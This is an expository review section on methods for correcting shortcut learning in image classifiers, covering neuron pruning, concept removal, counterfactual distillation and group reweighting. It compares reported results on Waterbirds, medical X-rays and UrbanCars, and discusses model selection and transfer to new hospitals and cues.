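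The setting m is useful when a cue is spurious for one class but not for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A model should ignore the timestamp when it identifies a tench, but it needs similar features to recognise a digital clock. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clocks and other related classes, while RR-ClArC preserved it when the penalty applied only to the tench score. To correct every class, they set each entry of m randomly to 1 or −1 for each image, which worked better than setting every entry to 1. If every entry were 1, a cue that raised one class's score and lowered another's by the same amount would not be penalised.

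The method can also correct spurious cues that a mask can't isolate, such as the brightness of the whole image. In a test with hand X-rays, RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images from 49.8% to 77.7%, while the 2017 loss, whose mask had to cover the whole image, left it at 49.8%. Dreyer and colleagues caution that the correction needs a well-aligned vector and that nobody yet knows how to choose the best layer.

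### Cutting neurons

CRAYON-Pruning, the other half of Lee and colleagues' method, removes whole neurons. It acts on the layer just before the final one, in four steps:

1. For each neuron, the software finds the three images that activate it most and marks the responsible patch in each with a red rectangle.
2. A crowdworker looks at each patch and says whether it is relevant. For Waterbirds, the question was whether the highlight was on the bird's body.
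3. If most of a neuron's patches are irrelevant, the developers cut the neuron.
4. They then refit the last layer on the original training data.

Unlike Deep Feature Reweighting, this method doesn't need a balanced dataset, because the last layer can no longer use the neurons that carried most of the information about the background. It also needs fewer answers from workers than judging saliency maps does. For Waterbirds, workers had only 2,060 different patches to judge, because some patches activated several neurons, while the saliency maps required about 9,600 answers.

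Lee and colleagues cut 1,034 of the 2,048 neurons in their Waterbirds model, and worst-group accuracy rose from 28.35% to 68.97%. This is close to the 72.31% that CRAYON-Attention reached by redirecting the saliency maps. On Biased CelebA they cut 1,871 neurons and reached 69.51%, well below CRAYON-Attention's 83.29%. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 76.04% on Waterbirds and 84.38% on Biased CelebA. The pruning must come first, because redirecting the maps may change what each neuron detects and make the labels outdated.

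CRAYON-Pruning needs labels for nearly all the neurons, while CRAYON-Attention needs few labels. This is probably because any unlabelled background neuron stays in the network, and refitting can give it more weight to compensate for the pruned ones.

Pruning also helped little on the nine-class Backgrounds Challenge. Lee and colleagues cut 407 neurons, and accuracy with shuffled backgrounds rose only from 78.27% to 78.61%, compared with 80.85% for CRAYON-Attention. A single label per neuron is again too crude, because cutting a neuron removes it for all nine classes, including any that depend on it.

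### Striking out named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes the features easier to judge. One part of the network scores each image on a set of concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach". A simple final layer then predicts the class from those scores alone. An expert can review the concepts and remove any that shouldn't affect the prediction.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, explain why deleting the marked concepts is not enough. The remaining concepts may contain some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted ones may have little left on which to base its predictions. Ordinary retraining can also bring the shortcut back. In one model trained on Waterbirds, the deleted concepts included "lake" and "forest", and after retraining the model relied on "water"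 and "bamboo" instead.

Their own retraining method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. The program scores every training image on the deleted concepts, so one judgement about "beach" produces a label for each image.
2. It makes a copy of these scores and the class labels, and shuffles the class labels in the copy to break the link between concept and class. It then trains a small classifier to estimate the probability η that a given combination of class and scores came from the shuffled copy. The image's weight is η/(1 − η).
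3. It adds pictures of the deleted concepts to some of the images with low weights, without changing their class labels. A waterbird on water might get some bamboo, for example.
4. The developers retrain the model on the weighted and edited images.

In the earlier example of 800 bird photographs, only eight waterbirds are on land, but shuffling the labels would produce about 200, since half of the 400 land photographs would then be labelled "waterbird". Each waterbird on land therefore has η = 200/208 and a weight of 25, while each waterbird on water gets a weight of 200/392, or about 0.51. The first weight is 49 times the second, the same ratio as in the balanced version of that dataset, but nobody had to label the backgrounds. The method also accepts continuous scores, so nobody has to choose a cut-off between groups.

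Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug with six computer science graduate students, who judged the concepts of two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses image patches as concepts, and Post-hoc CBM uses words and phrases. MetaShift contains cat and dog photographs, and its spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Correction | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
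|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug, weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because Post-hoc CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. CBDebug improved all four models, three by 5 to 8 points and one by 26 points. The 26-point gain is the least certain because the results behind that average had a standard deviation of 16 points.

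On Waterbirds, average agreement between two students judging the same model was 97.9% for PIP-Net's image patches and 51.4% for Post-hoc CBM's phrases. The students were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might have known better which phrases described real differences between the classes. But in both CBDebug and CRAYON-Pruning, deleting a concept deletes it for every class, so even an expert could not reject "water" for one class and keep it for another.

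## Whether the correction holds on new data with the same shortcut

A correction should at least work on new images from the same source once the cue stops predicting the class. This is the easiest kind of transfer, because the hospitals, scanners and cue are the same as in training and only the proportions of the groups change. In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested it under deliberately hard conditions, with few images and almost no exceptions to the shortcut.

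### Five corrections, eight exceptions per group

They used the same five kinds of images on which they had tried SpRAy: squares, smiling faces, blond hair, cancer tissue and follicles. Each version of the first four had 800 training images and 200 validation images, including only eight training images and two validation images from each minority group. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the class in 98% of the images. In the asymmetric versions, the class without a minority group was split evenly between the two values of the cue. The smallest follicle group had 93 training images.

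The test sets were much larger, except the one for follicles. The squares, smiling and tissue test sets each had between 1,600 and 19,400 images, with equal numbers in every group. They revealed shortcuts that were not apparent on the validation images. On the symmetric tissue set, the uncorrected network scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on the test images.

Delzer and Bender then applied five corrections to the same starting networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) refits the last layer on balanced data, P-ClArC projects out the cue's direction, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction, and CFKD adds generated counterexamples. Group DRO, the method for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, trains the whole network and gives each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels. The table gives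 average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for six of the nine settings.

| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
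| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

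Most corrections carried over to new images. Across the nine settings, average group accuracy rose by a mean of 19 points with CFKD, 14 with RR-ClArC, 11 with P-ClArC, 7 with Group DRO and 4 with DFR. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six settings and the second highest in two more. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four settings and RR-ClArC in three. Even good corrections often left accuracy low for one group. After CFKD, for example, the network still misclassified almost half of its worst group in the symmetric smiling set.

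Some of the differences are too small to matter. DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on the symmetric blond-hair set from 38.2% to 35.8%, but the worst group had only 165 test images, so the drop is just four more misclassified images. The follicle test set had only about 150 images in total, which probably explains why four methods have exactly the same worst-group accuracy.

The ranking is also specific to these conditions. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* varied the number of images and the strength of the link between shortcut and label for squares and smiling faces. With more images, DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD but still performed worse. With a stronger link, DFR and RR-ClArC got much worse, while CFKD changed little. DFR did much better in Xue and colleagues' Waterbirds tests, where it had far more minority images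 to learn from.

Correction helped less when the starting network was better. The same paper repeated the symmetric tissue test with UNI, a large network that other researchers had already trained on pathology images. With only a new last layer, UNI scored 70.6% before correction and 75.2% after CFKD. Fine-tuning UNI itself gave 67.9% before correction and 70.6% after. Both corrected versions did worse than the small network trained from scratch, which reached 78.7%, so starting from a large pretrained model does not remove the need for correction.

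### The tissue images that CFKD did not help

On the asymmetric tissue set, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The task, the two hospitals and the colour cast were the same as in the symmetric set, where CFKD had gained 23 points, so changing the group proportions was enough to remove the benefit. RR-ClArC didn't raise the average either, but it improved worst-group accuracy. The three simpler methods all helped, and Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%.

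Delzer and Bender examined the generated images but did not find the cause of the failure. The images looked plausible. Some had altered cells, as true counterfactuals should, and others had mainly altered colours. But judging whether an altered patch of tissue really shows cancer requires a pathologist, and nobody knows what the ideal edit would have looked like. Delzer and Bender also tried several other settings for CFKD, but a full search of the settings was impractical because each attempt requires generating thousands of images. A hospital in the same position might not notice the failure unless it had a balanced test set.

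### Advantages and handicaps

CFKD's teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage few users would have. The other methods had perfect group labels, which are also unrealistic, but labels for eight minority images contain much less information than such a network.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, 32 in most settings. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that last-layer retraining depends heavily on a held-out set with better group balance, but holding images back would have weakened the starting networks for every method. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed almost nothing. DFR gained 10 points on the follicle network, which classified only 81.6% of its 372 balanced images correctly. The poor results elsewhere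 are therefore weak evidence of how DFR would perform with proper held-out data, although someone with only 1,000 images would face the same shortage.

The comparison isn't independent of CFKD either. Bender helped create the method in 2023, and both researchers co-wrote the 2025 paper that revised it. The CFKD scores in that paper match the 2026 scores to the decimal wherever the two overlap, so they presumably come from the same runs rather than a replication. The DFR scores differ by four to nine points in four of the five shared settings. On the follicles, DFR scored 73.3% in 2025 and 82.7% in 2026, which cut CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. Delzer and Bender also used only one network design and one starting network per setting, and they describe their results as practical trends rather than an absolute ranking.

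### Choosing a model with two validation images

Most corrections have adjustable settings, such as the layer to act on or the weight of a penalty. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on validation images. When those images share the shortcut, selecting by plain validation accuracy tends to reject the better models. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) illustrates this with Waterbirds.

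Delzer and Bender therefore chose by average group accuracy. But a group with only two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. In the symmetric sets, getting one more minority image right raises the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, as much as getting 49 more images right in a majority group.

Suppose a corrected model still gets only 40% of minority images right. It has a 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, chance of getting all four minority validation images right. If a search tried 100 such models and their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 93% chance that at least one got all four right. A much better model, with 90% accuracy on minority images, would get at least one of the four wrong about a third of the time. Real models from one search tend to make similar mistakes, so the exact figures would differ, but a longer search still makes a perfect score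 by luck more likely.

In the experiments, the settings chosen on validation data were sometimes not the best ones for the test data. With P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond-hair set, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, while test accuracy was highest with it after the sixth. On the follicles, the search selected a cue direction from a linear classifier, and the corrected network scored 76.6%. It would have scored 81.1% with a direction from averages and otherwise identical settings. RR-ClArC has the most settings, needed the longest searches and gave the least stable results. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, which probably helped make it more consistent.

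CFKD needs no group labels at this stage because it uses feedback accuracy, but it then relies on the teacher instead. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes dividing the validation set into parts with different proportions of the groups, without knowing the groups exactly, and choosing the model that performs best on its worst part. The images can be divided by the model's own losses, because minority images are more common among those with high loss. This removes the labelling work, but the choice would still depend on the same two images per group.

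In other comparisons, settings were chosen on test data without the shortcut, which avoided the problem. The results show what a method can achieve with good tuning, but they are optimistic, since a developer with such data could also use it to choose among ordinary models.

### An earlier comparison with masks

In 2022, Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using masks on Decoy MNIST and on their clothing pictures with squares in the corners. Both datasets have 60,000 training images, so training data wasn't scarce. A program made all the masks, so the researchers could damage them on purpose. Incomplete masks covered half of the square, and arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle that touched neither the square nor the object.

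The table shows the change in test accuracy on the clothing pictures, in percentage points. A full correction would be worth about 31 points.

| Method | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 loss | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| The same penalty on Grad-CAM maps | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| The same penalty with influence functions | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
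| Reward for highlighting the object (HINT) | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples (from CAIPI) | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With correct masks, the 2017 loss removed essentially all of the square's effect, and two other methods removed nearly as much. HINT brought no improvement on the clothing images but gained 17.7 points on the digits. It rewards a network for attending to the object, which doesn't stop the network from also using the square.

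Arbitrary masks contain no information about the shortcut, so they should make no difference. But the contextual decomposition penalty gained 12.2 points with them, and on the digits it gained 17.8, almost as much as with correct masks. Much of its benefit in these tests therefore can't have come from the labels. Friedrich and colleagues say the method fails this sanity check, which is also a reason for caution about its good results elsewhere. With the influence-function version, by contrast, wrong masks could reduce accuracy to chance.

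The researchers also switched the corrections on after 50 rounds of ordinary training, when the network already relied on the squares. The network recovered with four of the six methods, but not with contextual decomposition or influence functions. This test matters in practice because people usually discover a shortcut in a finished model.

None of the methods raised accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions. The uncorrected network scored 88.4% on test images without patches, and the corrected ones scored between 80.3% and 88.4%. On a second test set, with the same malignant images but with benign images that had patches, the uncorrected network scored 93.0%, 4.6 points higher. The 2017 loss widened this gap to 6.1 points. Benign lesions with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, but these results give no sign that the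 loss weakened the shortcut. The researchers suspected the photographs contained further cues, and after correcting for the patches they noticed the network using dark corners.

### A newer comparison with weaker links

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested corrections on their own clothing pictures, with cues that matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They compared explanation penalties with a simpler method, which used the same masks to make extra training views that showed only the clothing. These views raised accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 points on average. The penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, even though the researchers chose the penalty weights on the same kind of image.

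These gains are much smaller than the 31 points in the earlier study, but the two are hard to compare. In Decoy MNIST and its clothing version, the square reveals the class in every training image. When a cue is right only half the time, an ordinary network relies on it less, so a correction has less to improve. The largest improvements did come when the cue was most strongly linked to the class. Clothing-only views worked best against corner patches and strongly linked backgrounds, which a mask can remove. They helped less against a colour cast over the whole picture, because the colour remains on the clothing. Combining the views with the penalties often gave worse results than the best single method.

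### How many labels, and how many mistakes

Masks for every image are usually unnecessary. Friedrich and colleagues found that the 2017 loss needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more. This makes sense because a penalty can teach the network to ignore a location, whereas a few edited copies hardly change the statistics of 60,000 images. CRAYON and Ghitu and colleagues' penalty also worked with labels for only some of the images. However, the squares look much the same in every picture, and a more variable cue would probably need more masks.

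Mistakes in the labels can do more harm than missing labels, depending on the kind of mistake. In the clothing test, when the labels covered only half of the square, the 2017 loss kept more than three quarters of its benefit, but counterexamples kept only about a tenth of theirs. The counterexample copies still contained the cue in the remaining half of the square, and they were added to a training set in which every original image had the whole square.

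The errors in group labels that matter most are majority images assigned to a minority group. Delzer and Bender repeated their tests with SpRAy's labels in the five settings where these were usable. Average group accuracy was lower than with true labels by a mean of 3.9 points for DFR, 3.4 for RR-ClArC, 3.2 for P-ClArC and 0.8 for Group DRO. The differences varied widely between settings. RR-ClArC lost 11 points on the follicles and ended up below the uncorrected network, but gained 7 on the symmetric squares, where the labels were nearly perfect.

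Much of this instability came from model selection. On the symmetric smiling set, RR-ClArC scored 57.0% with SpRAy's labels and 68.7% with true ones. Among the models trained with SpRAy's labels, the one ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. Training with the faulty labels could therefore still produce a good correction, but the researchers couldn't identify it using those labels.

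Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied how errors in the labels for the cue affect last-layer retraining. When only 5% of these labels were wrong, the leading methods that depend on them did worse on several public datasets than the researchers' own method, which doesn't use them. So few errors can do this much damage when one group is much smaller than another, as in Waterbirds. If annotators got the background wrong in 5% of each group, they would label about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land, while about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land would be labelled correctly. About half of the images labelled "waterbird on land" would then show a waterbird on water.

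## Whether the correction reaches other sites and other shortcuts

Delzer and Bender's test images came from the same hospitals as their training images and contained the same cue. A corrected model in everyday use will also meet familiar cues in new forms, hospitals with other equipment and patients, and cues that nobody has labelled. A correction carries over to these only under certain conditions:

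- If the same cue appears in a new form, such as a hospital tag in another typeface, the network has to represent both forms with the same internal feature. The correction must also have weakened that feature, rather than just teaching the network to ignore one corner of the image.
- At a new site, the core feature has to look much the same to the network as it did before. The network also has to ignore the cue at any value, including the colour cast of a scanner it has no images from.
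- If the cue is one that nobody labelled, it has to share an internal feature with the corrected cue, or the core feature has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

Using CRAYON's labels to correct another kind of network tests none of this, because the photographs and the cue stay the same.

### A watermark with new words

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. They put a transparent watermark repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" on every validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The network evidently responds to such a watermark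 whatever its wording.

One correction could cover many watermarks if it acts on the feature they share. When Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on images with randomly added watermarks, the drop in overall accuracy shrank from 25.4 points to 5.8. This shows that a correction can reduce a model's reliance on watermarks, but not how different a watermark could be from those used in refitting before the correction failed.

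Large pretrained models had the same weakness. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons when the watermark was present. This is probably because its web training images also include watermarked cartons.

### The same two hospitals with the cue reversed

A hospital's equipment and patients affect the whole X-ray, so a network can often recognise the hospital without a tag. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether masks could stop a network from using the hospital as a shortcut. They combined X-rays from the NIH and PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets 90% came from the NIH. In a second task, they linked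 pneumonia in the same way to whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back.

The hospital task used a single circular mask that marked the edges of every image as irrelevant, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders. The pneumonia task used boxes around the affected areas. The experiments compared several ways of using these masks, including the 2017 loss. GradMask similarly penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the relevant area and penalises any difference between the network's activations for the original and the shuffled copy. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies.

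The table gives the AUC on test images and the overlap between the saliency maps and the relevant area, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Hospital cue: AUC | Overlap | Beam cue: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cue not linked to disease | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
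| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The hospital cue lowered the ordinary network's AUC by 0.23, and the best correction recovered only 0.07 of that. A circular mask can't remove signs of the hospital from the middle of the image, which may be why the recovery was so small. ActDiff did much better on the beam cue, recovering 0.48 of the 0.56 lost.

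Better maps did not reliably come with better predictions. In the hospital task, training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC but slightly less overlap than ordinary training, while GradMask gave the best maps in the pneumonia task and predicted no better than chance. Overlap and AUC did rise together in an artificial test where networks counted crosses and a small box served as the cue. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location in the image. They also found that corrections can do harm when there is no shortcut to correct. When hospital and disease were not linked, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63.

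Both hospitals were in the training data, so the test did not include an unseen hospital. The results were also optimistic, because the researchers chose their settings using validation images in which the link was already reversed.

### Generated X-rays and unseen hospitals

Radiology models often do worse at new hospitals. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports drops of up to 24% in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the model correctly clears.

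Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested a correction on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data in *RoentMod*. The shortcut was using one disease as evidence for another. Their software, also called RoentMod, edits an X-ray to add a finding that the user names in a text prompt. When they added a lung mass to X-rays without any findings, a large model called Ark+ also raised its estimates for the other findings, by 20 to 58 percentile places.

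The experts in this study checked generated images rather than marking a model's errors. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 generated X-rays. They judged 93% of the images realistic, and for six of the eight findings, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two findings. They also used the readings to set some of the training targets. For example, 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs) also showed an enlarged heart, so they set the enlarged-heart target for such images to 0.92 instead of 0.

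Cooke and colleagues then trained a network on real X-rays from 20,000 NIH patients together with 136,000 generated ones. They compared it with a public network trained only on NIH images and reported AUC gains of 3–19% in internal tests and, for five of six findings, 1–11% in external tests. But they count MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, as internal in one passage and as out-of-distribution in another. Their image generator was trained on real MIMIC images, although the classifier wasn't, so MIMIC is not a fully external test. The table shows the change in AUC for each collection, in hundredths.

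| Test images | Enlarged heart | Oedema | Pleural effusion | Pneumonia | Hernia | Lung mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, held-out patients | +3 | +19 | +5 | +6 | +11 | +6 |
| MIMIC-CXR | +5 | +8 | +6 | +2 | +21 | −2 |
| PadChest | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +11 | −1 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | +7 | +5 | +3 | +3 | not tested | +1 |

The internal range matches only the NIH row, and the external range matches only PadChest. All five findings improved on CheXpert, which is also external. The gains at new hospitals are therefore real but mostly small. Excluding hernia, the average gain on PadChest was 0.014.

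It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing a shortcut. The two largest gains on NIH images were for oedema and hernia, the rarest of the six findings there, with 268 and 191 scans. More examples of a rare disease would probably help even if the network had no shortcut. The public network also showed less sign of the shortcut than a version trained on four collections, so there was less to correct. A fairer comparison would have trained a second network in the same way without the generated images.

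Training on images from more hospitals may improve results at new sites more than correcting shortcuts does. Ark+ had trained on six collections but not on PadChest, and it beat the corrected network on five of the six PadChest findings. Ark+ is also a different kind of network and uses larger images, so its training data may not be the only reason.

Each edit added one finding, and as a side effect the corrected network began to underpredict a finding when another was present. This could lead to missed diagnoses in a hospital, where patients often have several conditions at once.

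### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

A network can estimate a patient's age, sex and race from an X-ray and use them as shortcuts to predict disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether corrections for these shortcuts still work when a model is used at other sites. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, with 12 settings and three random starts for each combination. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often the network missed disease.

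Ordinary networks had large gaps between patient groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was about 20 percentage points. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap on other MIMIC images while keeping a similar AUC. DANN trains the network so that a second network cannot predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features.

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections. Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For pleural effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gaps on MIMIC and elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation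 and three had a positive one below 0.5.

A change of hospital can affect groups differently. At Stanford, a network trained there to recognise X-rays without disease called almost the same share of ill men and ill women healthy. On MIMIC, a dataset from another hospital, that share rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a network using only data from the original hospital. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and grouping, the networks whose internal features carried the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps at other sites than the networks with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN, which removes that information, was the best training method on average. This fits the condition for new sites: a network that still uses the cue but has balanced its errors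 for one hospital's patients may lose that balance elsewhere, and discarding the cue reduces that risk.

These correlations pool corrected and uncorrected networks, so they don't show how well an individual correction carries over from one hospital to another. The corrections also used patient records instead of expert judgements about errors. Race can be related to disease indirectly, for instance through income, and Yang and colleagues point out that such relationships may vary from place to place. That variation would affect expert labels too, because a cue that experts rightly reject at one hospital could carry some real information at another.

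### Two cues in one photograph

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to find out what happens to one shortcut when developers correct another. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car in 95% of training images. *GRIT* (2025), which uses the same dataset, reports that each class has 3,610 images in which both cues match the car, 190 in which only the background matches, 190 in which only the object matches, and ten in which neither does.

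Li and colleagues corrected networks using labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows, in percentage points, how far accuracy on each kind of test image was above or below accuracy on the usual mixture. "Discarding" means throwing away images until the labelled groups are the same size.

| Labels | Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
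| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Background | Discarding | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | DFR | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Object | Discarding | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | DFR | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Both | Discarding | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

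Every correction for one cue made the network more vulnerable to the other, which is called the "Whac-A-Mole" effect. When developers balance the backgrounds, the object still matches the car 95% of the time, so the network can rely on it more. But the results in the last column improved in every case, so the corrections still helped with the hardest images.

Labels for both cues prevented the effect, but accuracy on the usual mixture fell to 71.1%. Discarding images until all eight groups were the same size would leave only 80 images.

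Automatic labels did not solve the problem. Some methods use the mistakes of a partly trained network to estimate which images break the shortcut. After one pass through the data, the network relied mainly on the background. After two, it relied on the background and the object about equally. With the network from the first pass, one such method, EIIL, reduced the background gap to 4.2 points but widened the object gap to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap 6.8. Because the result depended on which network was used, labels from people who inspect a single version of a model might also miss a cue.

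The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Editing the texture or background of training images raised the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images.

### Why correcting one cue can expose another

How several shortcuts interact was still unclear in 2025, when *MiMu* (2025), which presents a correction for several shortcuts in transformers, listed it as an open question. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simplified linear model. The core feature and each cue have a strength s, and the margin for a group of images is

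M = s_core + Σ s (uncorrected cues that match the class) − Σ s (uncorrected cues that don't)

The model classifies the group correctly if M is above zero. Correcting a cue removes it from the sum. Suppose the strengths are 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object.

| Images | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
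| Only the background is wrong | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the object is wrong | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both are wrong | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The model had correctly classified images with only the object wrong because the background outweighed the object, and correcting the background removed that help. The smallest margin still rose, from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy cannot fall when developers correct another cue. Developers also don't have to correct every cue. If the object had a strength of 1.5, the car would outweigh it, and correcting the background alone would be enough.

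The theory assumes that the cues are independent within each class and that the corrected cues are replaced at random in every training image. Real networks are not linear, but Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was wrong. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background corrected, to 85.8% with the watermark corrected and to 98.2% with both corrected.

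The most direct test of transfer to unlabelled cues used photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. Alavi corrected four of the cues, then tested images in which the only wrong cues were among the other four. Accuracy on these images fell by an average of 42.4 points, with significant drops in 11 of the 15 groups and no significant rises. The conditions were harsh, because the network was trained from scratch and accuracy from the animals alone was only about 73% in the related test with four cues. But there was no sign that learning to ignore some cues had taught the network to ignore cues in general.

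There is also a basic reason not to expect a correction for one shortcut to fix others: the training data alone can't determine which features are core, as with the bird photographed in front of a lake, so someone has to supply that information for each cue.

### Correcting several cues together

Li and colleagues' solution, Last Layer Ensemble, requires developers to know the cues but not to label them in each image. Software edits the training images in a different way for each cue, for instance by swapping backgrounds, and developers train a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. Separate layers help because the edits can interfere with each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more. On UrbanCars, the method reduced all three gaps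 to between 2.1 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mixture.

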